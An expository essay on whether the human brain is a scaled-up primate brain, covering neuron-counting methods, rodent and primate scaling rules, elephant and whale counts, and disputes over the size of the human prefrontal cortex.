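# Is the human brain a scaled-up primate brain? Neuron counts, fossils, genes and the speed of human brain evolution

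## Three explanations of how humans came to learn so much

Humans belong to the hominins, the lineage that separated from the ancestors of chimpanzees and bonobos about 6 to 7 million years ago. Early hominins had brains about as large as a chimpanzee's. Over roughly the last three million years, brain volume about tripled, and humans now learn languages, do mathematics and build engines. Biologists and psychologists mostly agree on this outline but disagree about what had to change inside the brain. One explanation is that more of the same tissue was enough. Another is that a few small changes drew on abilities that had evolved over hundreds of millions of years. A third is that hominins evolved something substantially new.

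### Brain parts and priors

A neuron is a nerve cell that receives signals from other neurons and, when those signals are strong enough, sends its own along a thin fibre. A synapse is the junction where one neuron passes its signal to the next. Much of learning consists of changes in the strength of synapses. The cerebral cortex is the folded outer sheet of the brain. Perception, planning and language depend heavily on it. Most of the human cortex is neocortex, a six-layered kind that only mammals have. The cerebellum, which sits beneath the cortex at the back of the head, times and coordinates movement and probably also contributes to thinking.

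Innate structure means whatever the genome specifies about the brain before experience: its parts, wiring, cell types, learning rules and developmental timing. Because this includes learning rules, even a brain that had to learn everything would still have innate structure. Innate structure and learning often work together. Zador (2019), in *A critique of pure learning and what artificial neural networks can learn*, gives the example of young rats, which form a map of space in the hippocampus (a region important for memory) the first time they explore outside the nest. The tendency to make such maps is innate, while their content comes from experience.

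A prior is innate structure that makes a learner favour some conclusions over others, so that it needs less data. Zador illustrates the saving with a puzzle. Most people who see the numbers 2, 4, 6, 8 expect 10 to come next, but nothing in the four numbers forces that answer. The formula

2x + (4/3)(x − 1)(x − 2)(x − 3)(x − 4)

also gives 2, 4, 6 and 8 when x is 1, 2, 3 and 4, and then gives 42. Fitting a polynomial of degree k takes k + 1 points, so a learner who is open to every polynomial of degree four needs five numbers before it can settle on one. A learner who considers only straight lines needs two. (People's taste for simple sequences owes something to school, so this is an analogy for an innate prior rather than a clean case of one.) The saving has a price: if the sequence really did continue with 42, the learner who considers only straight lines could never find the rule.

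Every learner makes some trade-off of this kind. Zador cites the no-free-lunch theorem, a mathematical result that any learning method will do badly on some kinds of data. The human brain must therefore have some priors, and the disagreement is about how many it has and how old they are.

### A timeline

- Perhaps 540 million years ago, perhaps more than 635 million: the first nervous systems. Molecular clocks, which estimate when lineages split from the differences between their genes, put the deep splits among animals before 635 million years ago. Fossils point to the boundary between the Ediacaran and Cambrian periods, about 540 million years ago. *Moving and sensing without input and output* treats the date as contested, while Budd (2015), in *Early animal evolution and the origins of nervous systems*, argues for the late Ediacaran, near the younger end.
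- About 500 million years ago: the first vertebrates. According to Bennett (2021), in *Five Breakthroughs*, they already had a cerebellum, a set of deep structures for choosing actions (the basal ganglia), and the pallium, the tissue from which the mammalian cortex later developed.
- About 305 million years ago: the line that led to mammals parted from the line that led to modern reptiles and birds, on the dates in *Genetic Mechanisms Underlying Cortical Evolution in Mammals*.
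- About 250 million years ago: the six-layered neocortex, which *Neuron Names* places in the earliest mammals. It began as a small part of a forebrain that mostly dealt with smell.
- About 100 million years ago: the first placental mammals. By then, Zador writes, the neocortex already had its basic organisation.
- From 60 million years ago to the present: a long expansion of the neocortex in many mammals. *Digitized endocasts and brains*, a study of living and fossil specimens, puts its average share of the brain's surface at 15 per cent at the start of this period and 58 per cent today. The oldest undisputed primate fossils, about 55 million years old, fall near the beginning.
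- About 6 to 7 million years ago: the split between hominins and the ancestors of chimpanzees and bonobos.
- About 2.4 million years ago: the start of a rapid increase in hominin brain size, by the reckoning of *Delegation to automaticity*.
- A few hundred thousand years ago: *Homo sapiens*.

The time since the human lineage split from chimpanzees is a little over one per cent of the time since the first vertebrates, and the growth of the brain in *Homo* took about half of one per cent.

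### The three views

The scaling view is that human learning comes from a general primate learning system made larger and trained for longer, with little new innate structure. Cantlon and Piantadosi (2024), in *Uniquely human intelligence arose from expanded information capacity*, make the fullest case for this view's account of what changed in hominins. They use "information capacity" to mean the amount of information per unit of time that a brain can store and pass between subsystems such as memory, attention and learning. They argue that a genetic increase in this one general capacity is enough to explain what humans can do that other primates cannot.

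Cantlon and Piantadosi argue that a bigger memory, though only a difference in degree, can produce what looks like a difference in kind, such as language. OECS, the *Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science*, gives the example of the pattern ABAB, which an animal can recognise only if it can hold at least four items in memory. An animal limited to three will never see the pattern, however long it looks, but adding room for one more item may let it see the pattern at once. If many human abilities have thresholds like this one, a smooth increase in memory capacity would give a species many new abilities in a short time.

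The increase in neurons could also have evolved fairly easily. The number of cortical neurons depends on how many dividing cells the embryo has and how long they produce neurons, and Cantlon and Piantadosi point out that this period is longer in humans than in other primates. In a chapter of *In the Light of Evolution*, Herculano-Houzel (2013) found that the human brain's 86 billion neurons are about what one would expect of a generic primate brain of that size, and she suggests that the sheer number may account for the human advantage. Both accounts propose that the advantage comes mainly from having more neurons, but they differ on density. Cantlon and Piantadosi expect neurons to be packed more densely in the human cortex, whereas Herculano-Houzel found ordinary primate densities in a larger cortex.

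Spiders hunt from birth and colts walk within hours. Zador argues that this is far too soon for any learning method to explain, so most of what such animals know about the world must already be in their wiring. Humans inherited a brain with the same kind of history. On this inherited-structure view, small hominin changes worked because they drew on rich priors that had evolved over hundreds of millions of years. Zador quotes the roboticist Hans Moravec, who called deliberate reasoning "the thinnest veneer of human thought", resting on a much older knowledge of how to perceive and move. On this view, language and reason came late and quickly because they were not very hard to add once that foundation existed.

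Bennett's model shows what such a foundation might consist of. He proposes five steps, each of which depends on the one before:

1. Early animals with a left and a right side steered towards good things and away from bad ones.
2. Early vertebrates learned by trial and error which actions bring reward, and used maps of space to do so.
3. Early mammals used those maps to play out actions in imagination before taking them.
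4. Early primates modelled minds, their own and others', with machinery that had first modelled the world.
5. Early humans spoke, which would be of little use to an animal that could not guess what its listener knew.

Bennett offers this scheme as a first approximation, and its assignment of one function to each stage is a hypothesis. The anatomy behind it may be older than the scheme requires. *The neural bases of vertebrate motor behaviour through the lens of evolution* traces the basic connections and layout of the neocortex, though not its six layers, to the earliest vertebrates.

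The argument from age does not establish what 500 million years of selection produced, though. It could have been a large stock of priors about objects, space and other animals, or equally a single very good general learning rule that needs few priors. The late arrival of language suggests that hominins did not have to add much to what they inherited, but this is consistent with either possibility.

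On the new-structure view, hominins evolved substantial new innate structure. Cantlon and Piantadosi, who reject all versions of this view, list innate mechanisms that different researchers have proposed, including ones for grammar, recursion (putting a phrase inside a phrase of the same kind), relational reasoning, understanding other minds and detecting cheats. The best argument for the view starts from the fact that children in every society acquire a language, mostly without lessons, and no other animal does. A learner who had to consider every possible grammar would need far more speech than a child hears, so, the argument goes, the child must begin with priors about what languages are like. Apes have no language, so those priors had no use before the human lineage split from theirs and are presumably new. The new structure might be a changed connection or learning rule rather than a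 new organ. Bennett himself ties speech to altered wiring of the arcuate fasciculus, a bundle of fibres beneath the cortex that connects distant parts of it.

Cantlon and Piantadosi object that the candidates cannot all be the one key adaptation, and that a theory which adds a separate adaptation for each human skill makes no predictions. They also note that humans do better than other primates at plain memory and simple learning, which we would not expect if the key adaptation were a mechanism for grammar. This last point is the strongest because it shows that something general changed, though it does not rule out other changes. Their objection to positing many adaptations seems weaker, because evolution often produces patchworks.

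A short timescale also does not rule out new innate behaviour. Zador reports that closely related species of deer mice dig burrows of very different length and complexity, and that pups reared by foster mothers of another species still dig like their biological parents. Evolution can evidently change an inborn behaviour between closely related species. These findings do not show how much new wiring the change took, which is what we would want to know for language.

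### Total structure and added structure

People who argue about whether the human mind is innate often run two questions together. One is how much innate structure humans have in total. The other is how much of it hominins added after the split from chimpanzees. Leaving aside whatever the lineage lost,

total structure = inherited structure + added structure.

Human infants can tell faces apart soon after birth, which is good evidence that humans have innate structure for faces. But as Zador notes, monkeys raised without seeing any faces also prefer them on first exposure, so this structure is almost certainly older than hominins. It is part of the total innate structure of the human brain but not of what hominin evolution added, so it doesn't support the idea of a specially evolved human social mind.

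On the scaling view, hominins inherited a small set of priors from earlier ancestors, and evolution added little to it during the hominin period. The inherited-structure view differs only in that the inherited set was large. On the new-structure view, evolution added a lot during the hominin period, and the inherited set could have been small or large.

Comparisons between humans and chimpanzees can show only what was added in the human lineage, so they cannot separate the scaling view from the inherited-structure view. Cantlon and Piantadosi's theory, for example, starts from the chimpanzee mind, so its account of the hominin period would still hold if chimpanzees turned out to have many innate priors. Separating the two views takes evidence about what a brain contains before it learns, in humans or in other animals. *The sweet lesson of neuroscience*, in the magazine Asterisk, makes the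 further claim that a thoroughgoing scaling view needs. It describes the neocortex as a learning machine that begins somewhat like an untrained artificial neural network, beside a more rigid "steering" system in the brainstem and hypothalamus. The steering system is innate even on that picture, so the dispute is largely about the cortex.

The table sets out what one would expect to find if each view were right.

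| Evidence | Scaling view | Inherited-structure view | New-structure view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cell counts | Neuron number follows the primate trend, and ability rises with it | The same trend, but ability also depends on older wiring | Either the trend or local departures from it |
| Genomes | Few important changes since the split, mostly to growth and timing | Few important changes since the split, acting on old developmental programmes | Many selected changes that affect particular circuits |
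| Cell types | Humans and apes share nearly all types | Humans and apes share nearly all types, many of them very old | Types or connections that apes lack |
| Behaviour | Apes show partial versions of human skills; newborn animals have few specific skills | Apes show partial versions of human skills; newborn animals have many specific skills | Some human skills have no ape counterpart and depend on specific innate biases |

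Neuron counts provide almost no test of the new-structure view, because a brain could have an ordinary number of neurons connected in a new pattern. Genomes provide a stronger test, because a large amount of new structure requires changes in DNA, and those changes have to spread through a population within the time available.

Calculations about that time usually use a window of 2.5 million years, or 100,000 generations of 25 years, both round figures. The window begins close to the date that *Delegation to automaticity* gives for the start of rapid brain growth. It would contain 125,000 generations of 20 years, or about 83,000 of 30 years. If the important changes began at the split itself, there have been 240,000 to 280,000 generations of 25 years since then. The time since the first vertebrates is 200 times as long as the window, but it contains many more than 200 times as many generations,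 because most of our ancestors in that time were small animals that bred young.

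## Neuron counts across species

Cell counts can help show whether hominin evolution mainly added more primate brain tissue, but nobody had directly counted the neurons in a whole human brain until 2009. Textbooks gave 100 billion neurons and ten times as many glial cells, which support and insulate neurons. In *The Human Brain in Numbers*, Herculano-Houzel (2009) recalls asking senior neuroscientists about these figures in 2007. Most thought the numbers were well established, but none could name an original source.

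The old estimate of about ten glial cells per neuron was roughly ten times too high. *The Search for True Numbers of Neurons and Glial Cells* (von Bartheld, Bahney and Herculano-Houzel, 2016), a review of 150 years of cell counting, reports that studies of stained tissue had indicated a ratio of about one to one all along. The old ratio lasted for half a century because authors repeated it without checking its source.

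### Counting cells in dissolved tissue

Neurons are hard to count because their density varies widely across the brain. Castro-Fonseca, Morais and colleagues (2023), in *The influence of age and sex on the absolute cell numbers*, found 18.8 million neurons per gram in the cortex at the front of the human brain and 30.8 million at the back. In stereology, the main rival method, researchers count cells under a microscope in a sample of tissue slices and scale the count up to the volume of the whole region. If the sample includes too much dense tissue, the total comes out too high.

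The isotropic fractionator, which Suzana Herculano-Houzel and Roberto Lent introduced in 2005, avoids this problem by turning the tissue into a uniform soup:

1. Researchers fix the brain in paraformaldehyde, which hardens the tissue and preserves the cell nuclei.
2. They cut it into regions, cut the regions into small blocks, and weigh the blocks.
3. They grind each block in a detergent solution. This breaks the cells open but leaves the nuclei whole. Since nearly every brain cell has exactly one nucleus, counting nuclei amounts to counting cells.
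4. They add DAPI, a dye that sticks to DNA and glows under a fluorescence microscope, measure the volume of the liquid, and shake it until the nuclei are evenly spread.
5. They count the glowing nuclei in at least four tiny samples and multiply the average density by the total volume.
6. They treat another sample with an antibody that sticks to NeuN, a protein that the nuclei of most neurons contain and those of other cells lack. They check at least 500 nuclei and multiply the share that carry NeuN by the total number of cells.

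Suppose the samples from one block average 100 nuclei per 100 nanolitres. That is 1 million nuclei per millilitre, so 50 millilitres would hold 50 million. If 200 of the 500 nuclei in the last step carry NeuN, the block contained 20 million neurons.

The counts are quite repeatable. *Cellular Composition of the Brain of a Northern Minke Whale* (Avelino-de-Souza, Patzke and colleagues, 2025) reports that, with this method, counts from samples of the same block typically varied by less than 10 per cent. A few kinds of neuron lack NeuN, including the large Purkinje cells of the cerebellum, but they are far too few to change the total much. A more serious drawback is that dissolving the tissue destroys all information about the neurons' shapes, layers and connections.

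Azevedo, Carvalho and colleagues (2009), in *Equal Numbers of Neuronal and Nonneuronal Cells Make the Human Brain*, applied the method to the brains of four men who died aged 50 to 71. They found an average of 86.1 ± 8.1 billion neurons and 84.6 ± 9.8 billion other cells, where ± gives the standard deviation, a measure of how much the four brains differed. The cerebral cortex made up 82 per cent of the brain's mass but held only 19 per cent of its neurons, about 16 billion. Most of the rest, about 69 billion, were in the cerebellum, which is small but full of tiny neurons.

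### Scaling rules for rodents and primates

To find out whether 86 billion is a surprising number, one needs to know how many neurons a brain of that size would normally have. The answer depends on the kind of animal. Within an order such as the rodents or the primates, brain mass M and neuron number N roughly follow a scaling rule, a power law of the form

M = a × N^b.

Here a is a constant, and the exponent b sets how quickly brain mass grows with the number of neurons. If b is 1, a brain with ten times as many neurons is ten times as heavy. If b is greater than 1, it is more than ten times as heavy, so its neurons lie further apart.

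Herculano-Houzel reports that brain mass scales with the number of neurons raised to the power of 1.550 in rodents and 1.056 in primates. Ten times as many neurons therefore make a rodent brain about 35 times heavier, but a primate brain only about 11 times heavier. For the cortex alone, the exponents are 1.744 and 1.077, so ten times as many neurons make the cortex about 55 times heavier in rodents and 12 times heavier in primates.

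The difference seems to come from neuron size. According to *In the Light of Evolution*, glial and other non-neuronal cells have nearly the same density in every mammal that Herculano-Houzel's group had examined, across some 90 million years of evolution. Neurons therefore probably become sparser in larger rodent brains because each neuron, including its branches and fibres, takes up more room. In primates, the average neuron stays about the same size.

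Small differences in the exponent lead to large differences in brain mass at human neuron counts. Bownds (2007), in *why are primate brains smarter than*, quotes a calculation from the first study of the primate rules that, under rodent rules, a brain with 100 billion neurons would weigh more than 45 kg and belong to an animal of 109 tons. Under the primate rule, a 1.5 kg brain has 93 billion neurons, so a brain with 100 billion would weigh 1.5 × (100/93)^1.056, or about 1.6 kg. A rodent brain with the 86 billion neurons that Azevedo and colleagues counted in humans would weigh about 35 kg, whereas the heaviest known brains weigh about 9 kg.

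One can also fix the mass and predict the number of cells, as Herculano-Houzel does for a brain of 1.5 kg:

| | Rodent rule | Primate rule | Human count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons in the whole brain | 12 billion | 93 billion | 86 billion |
| Other cells in the whole brain | 46 billion | 112 billion | 85 billion |
| Neurons in the cortex | 2 billion | 25 billion | 16 billion |
| Neurons in the cerebellum | 10 billion | 61 billion | 69 billion |

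(Each prediction comes from a separate fit, so the parts do not add up exactly to the whole.)

The match for the whole brain is impressive because the primate predictions used no human data. However, the predictions extrapolate a long way, since the rule came from monkeys and prosimians (the group that includes lemurs and galagos) with brains far smaller than ours. In 2009, the evidence that great apes follow the same rule consisted of cell counts from the cerebellum of some orangutans and one gorilla.

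Later counts that include more species have changed the exponents. Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues give 1.130 for primate brains and 1.291 for the brains of non-primate mammals in general, a much smaller gap than the one between primates and rodents. In the cortex, however, the gap is still large, with exponents of 1.087 for primates and 1.576 for non-primates. The primate way of adding neurons with relatively little extra mass is therefore mainly a feature of the cortex.

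### What "linearly scaled-up" means

Herculano-Houzel calls the human brain "a linearly scaled-up primate brain". This means that across primates, brain mass rises nearly in proportion to the number of neurons, and the human brain has about as many neurons as this relationship predicts. The phrase does not mean that every part has kept its proportions, or that a human brain is wired like a monkey's.

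The human cortex does not fit the prediction particularly well. It has 16 billion neurons, while the primate rule predicts 25 billion for a brain of 1.5 kg. Part of the shortfall arises because the cortex weighs 1,233 g rather than the predicted 1,412 g. But even for a cortex of 1,233 g, the rule predicts about 22 billion neurons, so the human count is still more than a quarter too low. On these figures, neurons are packed less densely in the human cortex than the rule predicts. Herculano-Houzel describes the cortex as slightly below expectations, which seems to understate the gap. The neuron count for the whole brain is still close to the prediction because most neurons are in the cerebellum, where humans have slightly more than predicted.

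Scaling up a primate brain also changes its wiring somewhat. *In the Light of Evolution* estimates that the number of cortical neurons with fibres in the white matter, which links distant regions, grows as N^0.841, where N is the total number of cortical neurons. If so, a primate cortex with ten times as many neurons has only about seven times as many that send or receive signals over long distances. A larger share of its neurons therefore connect only locally, even if evolution has only enlarged the brain.

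A neuron count leaves out much that matters for learning, including how many synapses each neuron has, which cells it connects to, and how its synapses change with experience. It also leaves out how the neurons are divided among cortical areas. Herculano-Houzel accepts that differences in these features may matter and suggests that they work together with the large number of neurons. The scaling view and the new-structure view predict the same total number of neurons, but on the scaling view these differences would be mostly side effects of size, while on the new-structure view some would be separate adaptations.

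### Brain size relative to body size

Elephants and whales have larger brains than humans, so biologists who wanted a measure on which humans ranked first turned to brain size relative to body size. The encephalization quotient, or EQ, is an animal's brain mass divided by the brain mass expected for its body mass, based on a power law fitted across many species. An animal with an EQ of 2 has a brain twice as heavy as expected. Humans have an EQ between 7 and 8 compared with mammals in general, and a little over 3 compared with monkeys and apes.

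EQ is based on the idea that a body needs a certain amount of brain to run it, and any brain beyond that is free for thinking. Herculano-Houzel objects that animals with the same EQ can have very different amounts of spare brain. At an EQ of 2, an animal with a 10 g brain has 5 g to spare, while one with a 1,000 g brain has 500 g. EQ also places capuchin monkeys well above gorillas, but gorillas rank higher in a comparison of many cognitive tests. In the same comparison, absolute brain size predicted the ranking of non-human primates better than EQ did.

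The EQ also depends on which species are used to calculate the expected brain size. In Herculano-Houzel's own sample of primates, which contained no great apes, the human brain is within 10 per cent of the size expected for a human body. On that comparison, gorillas and orangutans are the exceptions, because their bodies are very large for their brains. Body size can change for reasons that have little to do with thinking, such as fighting between males, and it seems wrong for a measure of mental capacity to fall whenever a species becomes heavier.

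She prefers neuron counts to brain mass because neurons process information. A capybara's brain is heavier than a capuchin's, at 75 g against 52 g, but has fewer than half as many neurons, 1.6 billion against 3.7 billion. In the cortex, the capuchin has about four times as many, 1.1 billion against 0.3 billion. Most observers consider capuchins much more inventive than capybaras, but this is only an impression, and the animals differ in far more than their number of neurons. The ranking within primates is stronger evidence because their brains are broadly similar and researchers have given them comparable tests. But brain mass and neuron number rise together in primates, so the ranking cannot show which of the two matters.

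### Energy and cooking

A brain with more neurons needs more energy. The human brain makes up about 2 per cent of the body's mass but uses about 20 per cent of its energy, or 400 kilocalories on a diet of 2,000 a day. Herculano-Houzel argues in *In the Light of Evolution* that this is normal for a primate brain with so many neurons. If every neuron uses the same amount of energy, a brain with a third as many neurons, roughly a gorilla's number, would need about 130 kilocalories a day, about 270 fewer than the human brain.

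Herculano-Houzel has proposed that wild apes cannot get enough energy to support both a very large body and a very large number of neurons. Raw plants yield little energy for each hour an ape spends finding and chewing them, and an ape can feed for only so many hours a day. She suggests that cooking removed this limit, probably in *Homo erectus*, an early member of our genus. Heat softens food and makes more of its energy available to the body, so those who cooked could support a larger brain with less time spent feeding.

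Critics of the cooking hypothesis have mainly questioned its timing. Hominin brains began to grow quickly more than two million years ago, but firm evidence of regular fire use is much more recent. Meat, marrow and food pounded with stone tools could also have supplied more energy before anyone cooked. Energy may well have limited the number of neurons, even if cooking did not remove that limit. A better diet would explain how hominins could fuel more neurons, but not why having more neurons was an advantage.

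### How well do we know the human number?

The figure of 86 billion comes from four brains. Goriely (2024), in *Eighty-six billion and counting*, points out that four brains cannot fix an average for the whole species very precisely. The usual 95 per cent confidence interval for an average is

sample average ± t × s/√n,

where n is the number of brains, s is their standard deviation, and t is a factor that grows as the sample shrinks. For four brains t is 3.182. The margin is therefore 3.182 × 8.1/2, or about 13 billion, and the interval runs from 73 to 99 billion. The familiar ± 8.1 describes only how much the four brains differed.

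Goriely found a second study of whole brains, in which Lent's group used the same method on five women aged 71 to 84. They averaged 67 billion neurons, with an interval from about 61 to 73 billion, so the two studies' intervals barely touch. The women's brains were also lighter, averaging 1,291 g compared with 1,509 g in the first study. Scaling their neuron count up in proportion to brain weight would give 79 billion, which would remove most of the gap. Goriely doubts that weight explains the difference, because the heavier brains among the five did not have more neurons. But five brains are too few to reveal a relationship with size, just as the first study's four are too few to give a reliable average.

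Age and sex do not seem to explain the gap either, at least in the cortex. Castro-Fonseca and colleagues counted cells in 43 brains from people aged 25 to 87 and found no loss of cortical neurons with age. Men averaged 10.3 billion and women 10.0 billion, a difference well within chance. These figures are lower than the 16 billion of Azevedo and colleagues mainly because they leave out the white matter and the inner part of the temporal lobe. Azevedo's four brains averaged 12.4 billion for the grey matter alone, including that inner part. Differences in how laboratories dissect and process tissue remain a possible cause of the gap in the totals.

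Lent (2025), in *Yes, the human brain has around 86 billion neurons*, defended the figure. He stressed that human brains are difficult to study after death and that it is important to use a reliable marker for neurons, and he recommended caution in using such estimates. The difficulty of obtaining brains justifies a small sample, but it does not narrow the interval. Goriely is right on the narrow statistical point that "somewhere between 60 and 100 billion" is a fairer summary of the nine brains than "86 billion".

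The scaling claim can hold despite an error of this size, because the rodent and primate predictions are so far apart. Even 61 billion neurons would be about five times the number predicted for a 1.5 kg rodent brain. The exponent also changes little. A line drawn from the capuchin, with 52 g and 3.7 billion neurons, to the human, with 1,508 g and 86.1 billion, has an exponent of 1.07. If the human neuron count is 20 per cent lower, the exponent becomes 1.15, and if it is 20 per cent higher, 1.01. All three exponents are closer to the primate rule than to the rodent rule of 1.55.

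The more exact claim that humans have just the number of neurons expected of a primate is much less secure. For a brain of 1,291 g, the primate rule predicts about 81 billion neurons, and the five women had 17 per cent fewer. A 20 per cent error in the human total would be about 17 billion neurons, more than the entire cortex contains. Hominins could therefore have gained or lost several billion cortical neurons relative to the primate trend without a detectable change in the total.

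### Elephants, whales and the link with ability

Animals with very large brains should be a good test of whether the number of neurons explains intelligence. The first results were evidence against the simplest version of this idea. Herculano-Houzel's group counted about 257 billion neurons in the brain of an African elephant, three times the human number, but elephants, though clever, are not considered more intelligent than people.

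Almost all of those neurons, however, were in the cerebellum. Most mammals have about four neurons there for each one in the cortex, and the elephant has 45. Its cortex is about twice as heavy as ours but has only about 5.6 billion neurons, roughly a third of the human number. The counts for five species show how little the total and the cortical number need have to do with each other:

| Species | Brain mass | Neurons in the whole brain | Neurons in the cortex |
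|---|---|---|---|
| Capybara | 75 g | 1.6 billion | 0.3 billion |
| Capuchin monkey | 52 g | 3.7 billion | 1.1 billion |
| Northern minke whale | 2,684 g | 57 billion | 3.2 billion |
| African elephant | more than 4 kg | 257 billion | 5.6 billion |
| Human | 1,508 g | 86 billion | 16 billion |

The link between neuron count and ability holds if we count only cortical neurons instead of all the neurons in the brain. The biologists Gerhard Roth and Ursula Dicke argued in 2005, years before the elephant count, that the number of cortical neurons and the speed of nerve signals were the best correlates of intelligence across species. The elephant result agrees with their proposal. This history suggests that researchers didn't choose the cortical count just because it puts humans first, although the suspicion has some basis, since they had long searched for a suitable measure and had tried others,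 including the EQ.

Whales and dolphins are a harder case because the two counting methods disagree. Researchers using stereology had estimated about 13 billion cortical neurons in the minke whale, 15 billion in the harbour porpoise and more than 37 billion in the pilot whale, a large dolphin. If the last figure is right, a pilot whale has over twice as many cortical neurons as a human, and the number of cortical neurons explains why humans learn so much no better than brain size does.

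Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues tested the whale figures by dissolving the right half of one minke whale's brain. They divided its cortex into 148 blocks, counted the neurons in each and doubled the total. This gave 3.2 billion neurons for the whole cortex, a quarter of the stereological estimate. The rule for non-primate mammals predicts 3.4 billion for a cortex of that mass, while the primate rule predicts 35.9 billion. They conclude that the earlier studies greatly overestimated the number. Herculano-Houzel's group has suggested that those studies sampled too little of the cortex. By the new count, the minke whale has about as many cortical neurons as a baboon and fewer than a great ape.

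Counting the whole half-brain avoids the sampling problem, and the result fits the whale's land-living relatives well. But the count comes from one minke whale, a filter feeder rather than a dolphin, and the group that made it also holds the theory that the higher figures threaten. The group has predicted that a pilot whale has only about 3 billion cortical neurons, but it based that figure on the scaling rule for hoofed mammals rather than on a pilot whale's brain. Estimates for the same species differ more than tenfold, which is too much for ordinary variation between animals to explain, so a count of a pilot whale's cortex with the isotropic fractionator would be very informative.

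The methods also disagree about humans. One large stereological study found 23 billion cortical neurons in men and 19 billion in women, about twice as many as Castro-Fonseca and colleagues found in a slightly smaller region. The gap between the methods is about twofold in humans but fourfold in the minke whale, so results from one method can't be converted to the other with a fixed factor. Comparisons between species are safe only when all the counts come from the same method.

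Even if the low whale counts are right, neuron number is only loosely related to ability. Herculano-Houzel notes that humans have about three times as many neurons as gorillas, and gorillas about three times as many as baboons. Yet the difference between what humans and gorillas can learn looks far greater than the difference between gorillas and baboons. She argues that neurons work in combination, so ability may rise exponentially with their number, perhaps with thresholds at which new abilities appear. Cantlon and Piantadosi make a similar argument about memory.

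This answer could be correct, but it makes the theory harder to test. If ability can jump at unknown thresholds, a threefold difference in neurons is compatible with either a small or a very large gap in ability. To test the theory, researchers would have to say in advance how many neurons an ability needs, and nobody has done this for language. Neuron counts in other animal groups may help, especially in birds, whose small brains can hold surprisingly many neurons.

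## Brain layout, wiring and single neurons

Cell counts cannot show whether the human brain's neurons are arranged and connected unusually, so researchers use brain scans, stained tissue slices and electrical recordings. They have found many differences between humans and other primates, and each could be a matter of scale, tuning or new structure. A difference is a matter of scale if it follows from brain size by a rule that holds in other primates. It is tuning if an existing part has changed in size, strength or timing beyond what such a rule predicts. It is new structure if humans have a region, connection or kind of cell that apes lack. Tuning also changes innate structure, but probably takes far fewer new instructions than building a new part.

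### The prefrontal dispute

The prefrontal cortex is the part of the frontal lobe in front of the areas that control movement. People rely on it to plan, control impulses and keep a goal in mind. Anatomists have long suspected that humans have an unusually large one. *The prefrontal cortex* (2023) quotes figures from the German anatomist Korbinian Brodmann, who put the region at 29 per cent of the cortical surface in humans, 17 per cent in chimpanzees and 11.5 per cent in rhesus macaques.

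Gabi, Neves and colleagues (2016), in *No relative expansion of the number of prefrontal neurons in primate and human evolution*, counted neurons instead. They cut one hemisphere from each of eight primate species into 2 mm slabs and applied the isotropic fractionator. The prefrontal region held about 8 per cent of cortical neurons in both humans and the other primates. Barton and Venditti (2013), in *Human frontal lobes are not relatively large*, had already reached a similar conclusion from volumes, finding in five data sets that human frontal regions were as large as expected from the size of other brain structures.

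By contrast, *Exceptional Evolutionary Expansion of Prefrontal Cortex in Great Apes and Humans* (Smaers, Gómez-Robles and colleagues, 2017) found that humans and great apes have more prefrontal cortex than the trend in other primates predicts. *Quantitative assessment of prefrontal cortex in humans relative to nonhuman primates* (Donahue, Glasser and colleagues, 2018) compared scans of 60 humans, 29 chimpanzees and 19 macaques, and found that the prefrontal share of the cortex was largest in humans.

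Much of the disagreement comes from where each group drew the boundary. Gabi and colleagues counted everything in front of the corpus callosum, the thick band of fibres that joins the two hemispheres. This landmark is easy to find but leaves out some prefrontal cortex, and it leaves out more in humans than in monkeys. Donahue and colleagues also drew a boundary from the layers of the cortex, since most prefrontal areas have a layer of small, densely packed neurons that motor areas lack. A wider version for humans and macaques added areas without this layer that seem to serve thinking rather than movement. Their results show how much the choice matters:

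| Measure | Macaque | Chimpanzee | Human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of cortical grey matter in front of the corpus callosum | 10% | 14% | 15% |
| Prefrontal share, boundary drawn from cell layers | 13% | 17% | 21% |
| Prefrontal share, wider boundary | 14% | not measured | 26% |
| Share of white matter in front of the corpus callosum | 5% | 7% | 12% |

Prefrontal neuron counts also depend on where the boundary of the prefrontal cortex is drawn. *The uniqueness of the human brain* (2024) reports that the human frontal lobe holds 34 per cent of cortical neurons, and that 85 per cent of those are prefrontal if the prefrontal cortex includes the areas that prepare movements. By that definition, the prefrontal cortex holds 29 per cent of all cortical neurons, compared with 8 per cent in Gabi's count.

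Comparisons of the same brains can also give different results for volume and neuron number. Donahue reports, from Gabi's data, that the prefrontal region had 10 per cent of the grey matter in humans and an average of 7.6 per cent in two macaque species, but 8 per cent of the neurons in humans and 7.35 per cent in the macaques. The volume share is about a third higher in humans, while the neuron share is hardly different. Human prefrontal cortex therefore seems to have grown partly through an increase in the volume of tissue per neuron.

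The choice of reference region has an even larger effect. Smaers and colleagues compare the prefrontal cortex with areas that send it information or act on its output, such as the primary visual cortex, where signals from the eyes first reach the cortex. They argue that this is more meaningful than a comparison with the whole cortex. On Donahue's figures, the prefrontal cortex is 4.5 times as large in humans as in chimpanzees, and the primary visual cortex only 1.9 times as large, so the prefrontal cortex outgrew the visual cortex by a factor of 2.4. But the rest of the cortex, excluding both regions, is 3.8 times as large in humans, so it too outgrew the visual cortex, by a factor of 2.0. Most of the apparent prefrontal excess is therefore due to the slow growth of the visual cortex.

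### Proportion and prediction

In *Proportional versus relative size as metrics in human brain evolution*, a reply to Donahue and colleagues, Barton and Montgomery accept that the human prefrontal share is larger but point out that the share also rises with brain size among other primates. The human share is therefore unusual only if it is larger than expected for a primate with a brain that size.

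Bush and Allman (2004), in *The scaling of frontal cortex in primates and carnivores*, give a rule for working this out. Across 25 primates, they found that frontal cortex grows as the rest of the cortex raised to the power of 1.18. Donahue's chimpanzees had 23.2 cm³ of prefrontal grey matter and about 111 cm³ of other cortical grey matter, while the humans had 407 cm³ of other grey matter. The predicted human prefrontal volume is

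23.2 × (407/111)^1.18 ≈ 108 cm³.

The measured volume of the human prefrontal cortex was 105 cm³, almost exactly what this calculation predicts for an enlarged chimpanzee brain. The same rule applied to macaques predicts 21 cm³ for chimpanzees, somewhat less than the measured 23.2 cm³. Any unusual increase seems to have come before the human and chimpanzee lineages split. The calculation is rough, because Bush and Allman measured the whole frontal cortex, including the motor areas, and a line drawn between two species gives little information about the uncertainty.

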